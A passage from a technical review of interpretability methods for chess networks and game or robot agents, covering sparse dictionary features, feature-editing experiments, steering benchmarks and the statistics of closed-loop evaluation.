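The match also does not explain why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues propose that it makes the queen on h3 seem protected and the king seem safe, which biases the network towards cautious moves, an effect they call "defensive fixation". Ablating the pawn feature weakens a later queen-exchange feature by 37%, which supports this explanation. But when they edited the queen-exchange feature directly, with α = −2, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature.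 The same edit raised the probability of Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn almost eliminates that move. The queen-exchange feature may be part of the explanation, but most of the pawn's effect must come about in some other way.

Other work suggests how to extend the comparison beyond pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) examines a position where a related network gave a 37% probability to a pawn move that traps a rook. Removing one of the opponent's pawns, which makes the trap impossible, lowered that probability to 4.76%. Ablating a feature for trapped pieces should have a similar effect.

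In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) took a knight fork of the enemy king and queen and moved the king to a nearby safe square, so that the knight still attacked the queen but no longer gave check. This isolates a relation between pieces, which is what a tactical feature should represent. Litman studied attention heads and did not use a dictionary.

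One position is too few to say how often an edit matches the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves to test a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Replacing the model's late-layer activation on one board with its activation on the other produced the other board's best move in 66 cases. The model produced that move in 10 cases without a replacement and in 12 with an activation from an unrelated board. The experiment replaced whole activations, so it didn't test individual features, but the same design would work for them.

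A version for BT4 might use several hundred positions. In each, the experimenter would remove a piece, ablate the matching feature on the original board, and compare the probabilities of all legal moves. Ablating the same feature on a different square would be a useful control. The experimenter should also remove the piece from the previous seven boards in the input, or the network will receive a history that contradicts the current position.

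### Building a pathway for a move

Lin and colleagues found the features for their case study by building *reasoning pathways*, which are graphs of the features that most affect a chosen move. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ablate each active feature on its own and measure how much the move's probability changes. Keep the 200 features with the largest effects.
2. For each pair of these features in different layers, ablate the earlier one and measure the relative change in the later one's strength. If the later feature falls from 2 to 1.5, the effect is −25%.
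3. Keep the connections with an effect above 10%, and group features with related meanings by hand.

The connections come from experiments on one position, so they include the effects of attention and of all the layers in between. This also means that a pathway describes one move in one position and may not apply to other moves or positions.

Some pathways include later moves. In one position, BT4 sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare mate by a rook on h4. The pathway for the sacrifice contains rook features on h4, and a Lorsa feature carries information from h4 back to g6. This agrees with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which found that an earlier Lc0 network represents the squares of future moves and uses them to choose the current move. The pathway shows the features involved in more detail, though again for a single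 selected position.

### How much two candidate moves share

To look beyond selected cases, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two most likely moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The last column converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared features:

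| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (the top move leads by at least 80 points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (the top move leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

In confident positions, ablating a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate features.

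The low overall overlap supports this, but the difference between confident and confused positions is harder to interpret. When the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the other move has a probability of at most 10%. In most cases, ablations can then change that probability only slightly, so the move's 100 "most influential" features may be partly noise. Lin and colleagues mainly study moves above 25% for this reason. Also, because probabilities must add up to 1, a feature that strengthens one move in a close position tends to weaken its rival. This can place the feature in both sets even if it has no direct connection to the rival. Measuring effects on the moves' raw scores would avoid this problem.

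Influential features also concentrate on the move's starting and landing squares in later layers. This is partly because the network calculates the score from those two squares.

### From one position to thousands

All the tests of named features use selected positions and a single network, and the case study has no control edits with random features. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in its study of Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. With the rating set below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Strengthening random features raised this to 16.3%, while strengthening features related to the relevant chess concept raised it to 42.7%. The difference between these two results is much better evidence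 that the concept features matter than either result alone.

Evidence from many positions also suggests that Lc0 networks can play too cautiously. Sandmann and colleagues studied T82, a smaller Lc0 network, by applying its policy head to the activations of intermediate layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the policy from an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final policy did not. The correct move usually began a sacrifice, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

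They then calculated a direction that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and steered along it in a late layer. This recovered 71.7% of those puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and lost 129 it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less. The result makes "defensive fixation" more credible as a general tendency, although it comes from a different network and a direction that is not a dictionary feature. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering probably does more than restore moves the network had already found.

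Puzzles also favour reckless play, because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. In ordinary games, a less cautious network might win one game by finding a mate but lose three others by attacking too early. A closed-loop test in which the edited networks play complete games could settle this, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues ran one.

### Other dictionaries for chess networks

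An earlier attempt looked for planning by comparing good and bad continuations. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, took positions from computer chess tournament games and used an older convolutional Lc0 network to generate a strong line of play and a weaker one from each position. An autoencoder then learned from the network's activations along these pairs of lines. The autoencoder divides its features into common features c and differentiating features d, and its loss includes the extra term

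‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + and − mark the two lines and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The left part encourages the common features to be the same for both lines. The right part penalises a differentiating feature that is active in both. If its strengths are 2 and 0, the penalty is zero, and if they are 2 and 1, it is 2.

The separation did not work very well. A classifier for telling strong lines from weak ones reached an F1 of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Some features responded only to one square or one line of play. Poupart chose the examples by hand and made no edits, so it is unclear whether the network used any of the features to plan.

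The cross-layer transcoder in *Chessformer* is more recent, but it belongs to MAIA-3, which predicts human moves, and covers only two of its layers. These are the three studies side by side:

| | Poupart | *Chessformer* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network learned to predict | Moves chosen by search | Moves chosen by people | Moves chosen by search |
| Share of features active at once | 3.6% | About 10% | 0.18% |
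| Variance explained | 81% | About 98% | Over 60% |
| Edits to features | None | None | Yes |

The 10% figure assumes that the reported sparsity of 0.90 is the share of inactive features. The comparison is also rough because the dictionaries reconstruct different things, but it suggests that much of the low error in *Chessformer* comes from allowing far more features to be active.

*Chessformer* is more informative about the typical feature because it displays the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample since their order is arbitrary. Many correspond to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and some became clear only when the researchers looked at which squares activated them. Lin and colleagues tested features more rigorously, but they hand-picked them, so their precision figures can't be used to estimate how many of BT4's 491,520 features a chess player could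 name.

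## Editing a feature and measuring one decision

A label such as "wall to the east" describes when a feature is active. Ahmed and colleagues regard a label as confirmed only if strengthening the feature changes the robot's output in the way the label predicts. The test that takes the least work uses a single decision. The experimenter fixes one state, edits one feature and compares the action probabilities before and after. The result depends on which feature is edited, the form of the edit and its strength, and a poor choice of any of these can produce an effect that has little to do with the labelled concept.

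### Forms of edit

Let fᵢ be a feature's current strength and dᵢ its decoder direction. Every common edit replaces fᵢ with afᵢ + b, which changes the activation by a multiple of dᵢ:

x → x + ((a − 1)fᵢ + b)dᵢ

| Edit | a | b | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | −fᵢdᵢ |
| Clamping to a value v | 0 | v | (v − fᵢ)dᵢ |
| Adding the direction | 1 | α | αdᵢ |
| Scaling | any | 0 | (a − 1)fᵢdᵢ |
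| Scaling plus offset | any | any | ((a − 1)fᵢ + b)dᵢ |

Lin and colleagues made their strong edit to the bishop features in chess by scaling them with a = −1. A transcoder's features write to the sublayer's output, so the change applies there.

Ablation and scaling test whether the agent uses a feature that is already active. They can't switch on an inactive feature because any multiple of zero is zero, a limit that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes for TopK dictionaries of robot policies. To find out how the agent would react to a wall that isn't there, the experimenter has to clamp the wall feature or add its direction. Clamping sets the feature to the same strength in every state. Adding builds on the feature's current strength, so adding 1 gives a strength of 1 in an open cell but 1.9 beside a real wall where the strength was already 0.9.

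If a feature is nearly always active, a strength of zero may be abnormal. *Mean ablation* avoids this by clamping the feature to its average strength, which removes its variation but keeps its usual contribution. A gentler edit scales the strength by a = 0.5 and adds an offset b equal to half the average, which halves the variation and keeps the average the same.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

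The formula above edits the original activation. Another method is to edit the code, decode it and pass the result to the next layer, but this also replaces x with its reconstruction x̂. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this by computing the error e = x − x̂ and adding it back after decoding the edited code. The decoder is linear, so this gives the same result as the formula.

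To see why it matters, suppose the charger robot always makes the more probable move and its activation is x = (2, 0.7). The score for moving east is s = 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1, so it goes north. The encoder produces the code (1.9, 0.6, 0), and the reconstruction is (1.9, 0.6). The score is now 1.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.1, so the robot goes east before anyone has edited a feature. These are the probabilities of moving east:

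| Edit | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Ablate "charger in the next cell east" (inactive) | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Ablate "wall to the east" | 0.846 | 0.870 |

If an experimenter dropped the error and compared the result with the original agent, they would wrongly conclude that ablating the inactive feature had turned the robot east. They would also overestimate the wall feature's effect as 0.395 instead of 0.371.

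Some experimental designs make it impractical to keep the error. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) replace the activations of a language model at every layer in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, so errors in early layers affect later ones. Their baseline for each edit is the same network with its activations still replaced and the steering strength at zero, and they report separately how far this baseline departs from the original network. In the example, measuring against such a baseline would give the wall feature an effect of 0.870 − 0.525 = 0.345.

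Keeping the error also has a drawback, because the error may contain part of the concept. After the ablation, the robot's activation is (2, 0.1), so a little of the wall signal remains. If ablating a feature has no effect, the agent may still be using the concept through the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

### A feature that detects may not act

Suppose two neurons always have the same value in recorded games, but the policy uses only the second to choose its action. The first neuron predicts the action perfectly, but editing it does nothing, and no analysis of the recordings could reveal this. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that, for a broad class of possible networks, recordings can't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction in which the recorded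 activations never vary.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this distinction matters in language models. They listed the words that each feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. A feature's *input score* is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those words. Its *output score* measures how much the highest-ranked of those words gains in rank and probability when the experimenter strengthens the feature on a neutral prompt. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect, and strengthening it far enough made the model repeat "school".

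The most selective feature may also be a poor choice. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 features that are active when a particular person in a sentence is about to receive something. The feature for Sid was 321 times as strong when Sid was the recipient as when Sid was the giver, but ablating it lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.34. The feature for Jane was 19 times as strong when Jane was the recipient, and ablating it lowered the preference by 1.16. Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, the negative correlation could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), but there is no sign that the most selective features had the largest effects.

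The extra loss term that Tan and colleagues used makes the problem harder to notice, because it encourages features to correlate with actions.

### Correlation, gradients and measured effects

A better way to rank features is to estimate what an edit would do. The gradient of an action's score gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. If an edit adds Δ to the activation, the predicted change in the score F is

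Δ · ∇F(x)

averaged over states. One backward pass per state is enough to make this prediction for every feature.

For the charger robot, the gradient of the score s is (1, −3). Ablating a wall feature with strength 0.6 adds (0, −0.6), so the predicted change in s is 1.8. This is exact because s is linear. The gradient of the probability is less accurate because probabilities level off near 1. With it, the predicted rise is from 0.475 to 0.92, but the actual value after the edit is 0.846. Predicting scores or log-odds and then running the edit is therefore safer.

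Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients and a linear probe predict the effect of ablating a feature in four language models. The probe turns a correlation into a predicted effect. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe read only the last word of the prompt, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. This is partly why its figures look worse than guessing.

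They also tested how often each method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest measured steering effect. The gradient did in 16 of 28 comparisons, a statistical measure of feature importance in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1. These comparisons set the steering strength to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half the actual effect for most features.

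| Selection by | Work required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Recorded activations and labels | Finds features that detect a concept but may not affect the action |
| Gradient | One backward pass per state | Unreliable for large edits |
| Measured effect | One forward pass per feature and state | Expensive for large dictionaries |

Measuring the effect of each of 600 live features in 1,000 states takes 600,000 forward passes, which is manageable for a network as small as DuPlessie's Ms. Pac-Man agents. The chess network has 57,600 feature activations in a single position, so it makes sense to use gradients to choose a few hundred candidates and measure only those.

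Ranking features individually can also miss a concept that the dictionary has split across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similarly close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so adding such neighbours to the selection can help.

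### Choosing the strength

Ablation has no strength to tune, which is one reason to begin with it. For other edits, the experimenter should measure a *dose-response curve*, which shows the action probabilities at several strengths. In an open cell, where x = (2, 0), the charger robot's probability of moving east is 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27 when the wall feature is clamped to 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. If the feature rarely exceeds 1 in normal play, the curve should stop at 1. At a strength of 5, the next layer would receive an activation unlike any it received in training.

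A reasonable grid uses the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of the feature's strength on frames where it is active. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) similarly clamps features to one or two times their average on examples where the concept was correctly detected. A strength that is normal for the feature can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the state. For example, "wall to the east" and "charger in the next cell east" each occur in the charger game, but never together.

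Experiments on language models show what can happen when a feature is pushed outside its normal range. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested features related to refusing requests at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. For one dictionary, 88 of 100 features produced this increase, at a median strength of 3. But about 24% of the outputs for that dictionary's layer were degenerate, such as those repeating one word, and had to be excluded. An agent's equivalent might be a policy that gives the same action probabilities in every state. The experimenter can check for this by applying the edit in states that call for different actions.

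Khan and colleagues also found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary needed less steering strength, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. A feature that is easy to steer may therefore be less specific, because the edit also strengthens its neighbours. The study did not measure off-target effects, so this is untested.

As with labels and thresholds, the experimenter should choose the strength on one set of states and report the effect on another.

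### Controls

A single-decision test needs several controls, because almost any large enough disturbance will change some actions:

- Edit random features that are active in the same state, with changes of the same length. Kaneko and colleagues compare the most active features with others of matched strength.
- Add random directions of the same length.
- Add a *dense steering vector*, usually the average activation on frames with the concept minus the average on frames without it. It needs labels but no dictionary.
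- Apply the same edit in states where the concept is irrelevant, to measure off-target effects.
- Repeat the ablation with the matching feature from a dictionary trained with another seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for an image encoder and compares the two changes in its output.

Random directions can be a weak control in a large layer, because the next layer may use only a few of its dimensions. A wall direction of length 1 changes the charger robot's score by 3, while a random direction of the same length in two dimensions changes it by about 2 on average. If the layer had 512 dimensions and the next layer still used only two of them, that average would fall to about 0.11, and the effect of almost any dictionary feature would seem unusually large. Randomly chosen dictionary features are a fairer control, since they lie in directions the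 network uses.

Comparing the feature edit with a dense vector tests whether the dictionary was worth training. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) makes a similar comparison for robot policies, using a vector built from SAE features as a baseline for methods that use the raw activations.

Controls can change how a result is interpreted. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a network to choose which feature of a language model to strengthen at each word. This raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 41.5% to 49.1%. Strengthening the most active feature gave 48.0%, and strengthening a random one gave 45.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the learned choice. On ambiguous questions that test for social bias, the learned choice gained 5.7 points and neither control helped. On a multiple-choice exam, restricting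 the model to valid answer letters raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%, almost as high as the 55.6% with steering. An edit to a game agent could similarly appear to improve its strategy when it only prevents illegal moves.

Edits of equal length can still disturb the output by very different amounts. Kaneko and colleagues therefore adjust each method's strength until it changes the output distribution equally, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

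KL = Σ p₀(action) ln(p₀(action)/p₁(action))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The next step is to compare how much of the intended change each method achieves. This comparison works for an agent with many actions but not for one with two. With two actions, the starting policy, the direction of change and the KL divergence together determine both probabilities, so all methods with the same KL divergence would get the same result.

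### Do sparse features steer better than simple methods?

In language models, the answer has depended on how researchers chose the features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts taken from automatic labels of SAE features. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. These are averages over two layers in each of two models:

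| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The difference-between-averages method used 144 labelled examples per concept. Using the same examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. This is some of the clearest evidence that detection is the wrong criterion for choosing a feature to edit.

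Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger model after removing features with output scores below 0.1. The test scores at the two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. However, their own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail, while the scores for the other methods include every concept.

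Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, from May 2026, changed more of the set-up:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic labels written by a language model | Tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange forums |
| Features | A sample of 500 | The 50 that best matched a tag, after an output-score filter |
| Edit | Adds the decoder direction | Clamps the feature and keeps the reconstruction error |
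| Choice of strength | 5 instructions, then tested on 5 others | 20 instructions, with repeated cross-validation |

With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept, so the two set-ups may differ less in this respect than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Clamping and tuning are probably not the main reason for the higher scores, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their public labels, the scores were similar to AxBench's. Removing the output-score filter also made little difference, so the better labels and the selection of the best matches are the most likely explanation.

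Prompting scores also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were easier. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept.

The results are compatible because a feature picked by its automatic label usually steers poorly, while one with a carefully tested label can steer about as well as fine-tuning. Prompting was the strongest baseline in these experiments, but most agents, such as a chess network or a drone, can't follow a written prompt. The dense vector can still be used with these agents, and in AxBench it beat the SAE feature on 58.7% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

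### Training a transcoder to limit side effects

Instead of looking for a more specific feature, one can change the layer that receives the edit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, published in September, replace one MLP sublayer of a language model with a transcoder and train it while steering is switched on. The loss has three parts:

L = L_target + L_protect + L_off

L_target rewards the intended behaviour under steering. L_protect is the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on behaviour that steering should not change, and L_off is the same divergence with steering off. Training adjusts the transcoder and a temporary steering vector together. The researchers then freeze the transcoder, discard the vector and use an existing method to fit a new one, restricted to 256 features chosen in advance.

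The target was a preference for accepting correction, and the side effect was compliance with harmful requests. These are the results for a steering vector trained only on the target, with harmful requests from datasets that the transcoder had not trained on:

| Model | Measure | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Target | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
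| | Harmful compliance | 11.4% | 42.5% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Target | 76.7% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| | Harmful compliance | 17.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Target | 73.2% | 82.0% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| | Harmful compliance | 10.9% | 35.0% | 11.1% | 12.9% |

The reduction in harmful compliance is large, but the replacement itself changed the target behaviour before any steering. On Gemma-3-12B, that change accounted for 5 of the 11 points gained. Steering added 8.9 points to the original network's unsteered result and 5.9 to the replacement's, so its effect was about a third weaker in the replacement. Weaker steering can't explain most of the benefit, because the increase in harmful compliance fell by more than 90%, from 24.1 points to 1.8.

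The main comparison is between the original layer and the trained replacement, so it doesn't show whether sparse features are necessary. A dense layer trained with the same three losses might do as well. Yu and colleagues also don't add back the reconstruction error. This is acceptable for controlling a model but not for explaining it, because the edited features belong to a modified network and are weak evidence of how the original one worked.

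### What should carry over to agents

The same lessons should apply to agents, since keeping the error, testing effects instead of correlations, and using random features as controls don't depend on language. Some measurements are also easier with agents. An agent with nine joystick positions gives its whole output distribution in one pass, and no language model has to judge the result. The experimenter can measure the intended effect in states where the concept matters, and the average KL divergence in states where it doesn't.

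Lucky results are also more common when the agent has few actions. If a random feature is equally likely to favour any of four moves, it has a 25% chance of favouring the one its label predicts. A convincing test therefore needs many states and several features, with predictions written down in advance.

The tests should also include unfamiliar levels. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the name features remained active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A wall feature might likewise activate on walls in a new maze but contribute much less to the choice of move.

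Other findings are less certain to transfer. Features that act on the output were concentrated in the last third of the language models, but an agent with only a few layers, or a recurrent one that reuses its layers, may have no such division. The link between crowded directions and low steering strength comes from refusals in language models. A test in one fixed state is not enough for methods that adjust the edit as the state changes, such as *SteerAct* (2026) for robots.

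Supervised transcoder replacement would be easy to try on a game agent. L_target could reward avoiding a wall, and the other two losses could compare the edited agent's action probabilities with the original policy's. Choosing the protected states would be harder, because the edited agent may reach states that the protection data doesn't include, whereas a language model's designers can collect harmful requests in advance.

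## Checking behaviour over whole episodes

An edit that does exactly what its label predicts in one fixed state may have a different effect, or none, over a whole episode.

### Why a correct single-decision result can fail in play

Suppose the charger robot is in a long corridor, two moves from the charger. At each step it moves towards the charger with probability p and away from it otherwise, so it needs 2/(2p − 1) moves on average. An edit that lowers p by 0.05, from 0.95 to 0.90, raises this average from 2.2 to 2.5, because the robot's later moves usually correct a wrong step. An edit that lowers p by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.55, raises the average from 10 to 20.

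An effect that appears in every test of single decisions can also disappear over a whole episode, as the agent reaches new states. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied policies for simulated robot arms, trained on human demonstrations with noisy readings of an object's position. The policies had learned to rely less on the reading. When Malili shifted it slightly in recorded states, some policies changed their action only a quarter as much as policies trained without noise. Malili then ran whole episodes with a constant 10 mm error in the reading. In all 15 policies that qualified for the test, the arm's aim moved further than the single-decision result implied, and in 8 of them it moved by almost the full 10 mm.

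The likely reason is that demonstrators steer towards the object, so in the recorded data the arm's position is a good clue to where the object is. When the agent acts on a wrong reading, the arm moves towards the wrong place, and its position then seems to confirm that reading. In a simple model of this effect, where each new estimate is 25% reading and 75% previous estimate, a 10 mm error in every reading shifts the estimate by 2.5 mm after one decision, 7.6 mm after five and 9.4 mm after ten. An agent trained by reinforcement learning practises in states that it reached by itself, so it may be less prone to this mistake, although it has never practised with the edit switched on.

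Small errors can also grow without any such feedback. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added one small error to a robot arm's action and fitted

ln(distance from the undisturbed run after j steps) ≈ a + λj

In demonstrations of a lifting task, the distance clearly grew (at least doubled) over 24 steps from 21% of starting states and clearly shrank from none. Over the first 8 steps, it at least doubled from 70% of starting states, so growth was mostly early and then levelled off. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the error shrink. The measured effect of an edit can therefore depend heavily on how long the experimenter tracks it.

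Errors may also make further errors more likely. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this by assuming, without measurements from robots, that every error adds a constant k to the error rate. With a starting rate of 1% and k = 0.01, an agent would make about 6.3 errors in 200 steps on average, compared with 2 if errors were independent.

Single-step tests are useful for first screening. *WorldToken* (2026) compares 50 robot policies and finds a rank correlation of −0.98 between error on recorded actions and success when the policies are run. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between a safety-based score on recorded driving and performance in simulation, though for only eight driving systems. However, these policies differ widely in quality, and *WorldToken* cautions that its correlation does not extend to ranking nearby checkpoints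 of a policy. An edited agent is usually much closer to the original than two separately trained policies are to each other, so single-step tests may not rank the two reliably.

### A closed-loop protocol

The following protocol tests an edit in play:

1. Before running anything, write down which behaviour should change, in which direction and by how much. List the behaviours that should stay the same, with the largest change you would accept in each.
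2. Run the four versions of the agent in the table below from the same starting seeds.
3. Measure the target behaviour, the return and the off-target effects over complete episodes.
4. Repeat the test on levels that played no part in training the dictionary, choosing the features or tuning the edit. Include some levels of a new kind, such as larger rooms or different opponents.

| Version | Compare with | What the difference measures |
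|---|---|---|
| Untouched agent | – | – |
| Reconstruction only | Untouched agent | Damage from inserting the dictionary |
| Edited agent | Reconstruction only | Effect of the edit |
| Random edit | Edited agent | How much depends on the chosen features |

If the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, the second version is identical to the first and can be left out. The random edit should change the same number of features as the real edit, by similar amounts. If the experimenter tuned or trained the real edit, the random one needs the same tuning or training, or the extra effort will give the real edit an unfair advantage. The random edit matters as a control because *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* found that strengthening a randomly chosen feature could make a robot lift a bowl higher, much as strengthening a selected feature did.

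The definition of success can hide off-target effects. In a sample report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the stated criterion counts a run as a success if an energy bar ends up on a tray, even if the robot hits other objects on the way. The person judging each run did not know which policy was in control. An evaluation of an edited agent should measure collisions separately. Graded measures, such as the time to the goal or the smallest distance from an obstacle, can also reveal changes too small to turn a success into a failure.

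The choice of test levels can also hide harm. *Latent Activation Editing* tested edits to a quadrotor policy on 2,600 configurations in which the original policy collided at least once. The researchers removed all randomness from the simulator and replayed each configuration with and without the edit, so any difference came from the edit. Total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583. But because the original policy collided in every configuration, the test can't show whether the edit causes collisions in episodes that would otherwise be safe. Such collisions may be rare, since the edit was active only when a classifier detected danger, and the classifier was right on 99.3% of safe trajectories. Measuring them would require a random sample of ordinary episodes.

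### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of episodes and an edit lowers this to 75%. For independent runs, the usual approximation for the number of episodes in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

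A test of all four versions would therefore need 4,360 episodes. Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer episodes, 290 per condition for a fall to 70% and 79 for a fall to 60%. Detecting a change in a rare event takes more, about 2,310 per condition for a rise in crashes from 1% to 2%.

Many robot experiments are much smaller than this. *RoboLab* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50% as about ±30 percentage points with 10 episodes and ±10 with 100. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the same trained policies twice on a physical arm, and the two results differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time.

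*Physical AI* (2026) points out that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. Eight drones that share a room likewise count as one trial, because one drone's swerve can cause another's crash.

#### Using the same seeds

Some starting positions are hard for every version of the agent. If both versions play from the same seeds, much of this variation cancels. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the estimated difference for n pairs:

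(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two versions' results, and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. If the standard deviations are similar, pairing has the same effect as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). In Sharma's economic simulations, ρ ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The seeds there also controlled how the policies were trained, so editing a finished agent may give different correlations.

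With successes and failures, what matters is the share of seeds on which the two versions get different results. Call this share q and the difference in success rates δ. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses this formula for the number of pairs:

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − δ²))² / δ²

These are the results for a fall from 80% to 75%:

| Seeds with different results | Only the original succeeds | Only the edited agent succeeds | Pairs needed |
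|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (no correlation) | 20% | 15% | 1,096 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 625 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 155 |

Each pair has one episode per condition, so when 10% of pairs disagree, the experimenter needs less than a third as many episodes as with independent runs. A pilot of 100 seeds gives a rough estimate of q. The analysis must also account for the pairing. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the standard or "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, because the exact conditional version has noticeably less power.

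Starting two runs from the same seed is often not enough to keep their random events matched. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya et al., 2024) explains that most disease simulations take all their random numbers from one sequence. If one run uses a single extra number, every later number in that run serves a different purpose, and the two runs soon behave as if they had different seeds. The paper's method gives each kind of decision its own sequence and sets that sequence to a known position at every time step. In some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. A game simulator could similarly use separate sequences for opponents' moves, sensor noise and the agent's choice of action. The episodes will still diverge once the edited agent goes somewhere else, but the edit will have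 caused that difference.

Stopping early can save more episodes if the test allows it. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test for comparing two policies, which allows repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that such tests need 25–35% fewer trials than tests with a sample size fixed in advance.

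### Steering quadrotors with learned edits

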